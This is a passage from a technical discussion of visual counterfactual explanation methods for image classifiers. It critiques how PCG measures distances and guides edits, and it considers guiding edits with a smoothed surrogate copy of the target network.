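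The formula for the PCG distance suggests that adversarial changes get small distances, not large ones as the PCG researchers argue. It counts only changes that the robust network responds to, and robust training teaches a network to ignore adversarial patterns. In the two-pixel example, a robust classifier with weights $(1,0)$ ignores $x_2$. The distance from the image $(1,0)$ to $(1,-0.21)$ is therefore zero, yet this change flips the prediction of the ordinary classifier with weights $(1,5)$. The example illustrates Freiesleben's doubt about distance measures.

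PCG probably avoids adversarial examples for two other reasons. The generator cannot draw every faint pattern, and the search starts from a real photograph that the target already assigns to the intended class. Little is then needed from the target's gradient, because the path only has to move back towards the original photograph while staying in that class. The four competing methods all started from the original photograph, where adding a faint pattern can be the quickest way to change the target's classification. The PCG researchers call their starting point critical, but they did not test it with an ordinary network's distance. They compared distances only on paths between two fixed pictures, where the robust distance gave smoother transitions.

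PCG therefore only partly answers the objection to cone projection. The robust network no longer pushes the image towards a class, but the real photograph supplies that class's features. When a cat is turned into a dog, the dog's muzzle and ears are there from the start, whether or not the target classifier uses them. The target classifier mainly determines how much of the dog can disappear before its prediction changes back to cat.

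The choice of starting photograph made little difference to the edits. With 15 different photographs of dogs, the edits of the same cat differed from one another only about a fifth as much as two random dogs do. But all 15 photographs showed complete dogs, so we can't tell from this test which features the target needed. Changing the target would be more informative. The researchers show edits for two different networks, and the ears, muzzle and fur changed in both cases. As with the stupas and churches in the DVCE experiments, the networks may use the same features, or the method may supply them.

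### Smoothing the target itself

The gradient can also come from a smoothed copy of the target, as in Bender and colleagues' 2025 work on the design of visual counterfactual explainers. Randomized smoothing would work poorly here, because an ordinary classifier is unreliable on the noisy copies of the image. Denoising the copies first would help, and ACE already does this in part by combining a diffusion model with a classifier. A more flexible option is to train a second network to reproduce the target's outputs while keeping its own gradient smooth.

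Such a copy is still an auxiliary classifier, but it learns from the target's predictions instead of the dataset's labels. A copy of an untrained network would learn its meaningless predictions, so with an unconditional diffusion model the copy should add no recognisable class features. If a target had learned to associate apples with watermarks, the copy could learn this too, even if a robust classifier trained on clean data would not. In principle, using a copy answers the objection to cone projection more directly than replacing the robust classifier with a diffusion model's implicit classifier.

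However, smoothing removes any faint patterns that the target uses to tell real photographs apart, so the copy cannot reproduce their effect. It may rely instead on visible features that the target uses less. Freiesleben's warning about surrogate models applies here, but the problem can be measured by comparing the two networks' predictions on real photographs, especially those where visible features are missing or misleading. Where the predictions differ, an edit guided by the copy is poor evidence about the target.
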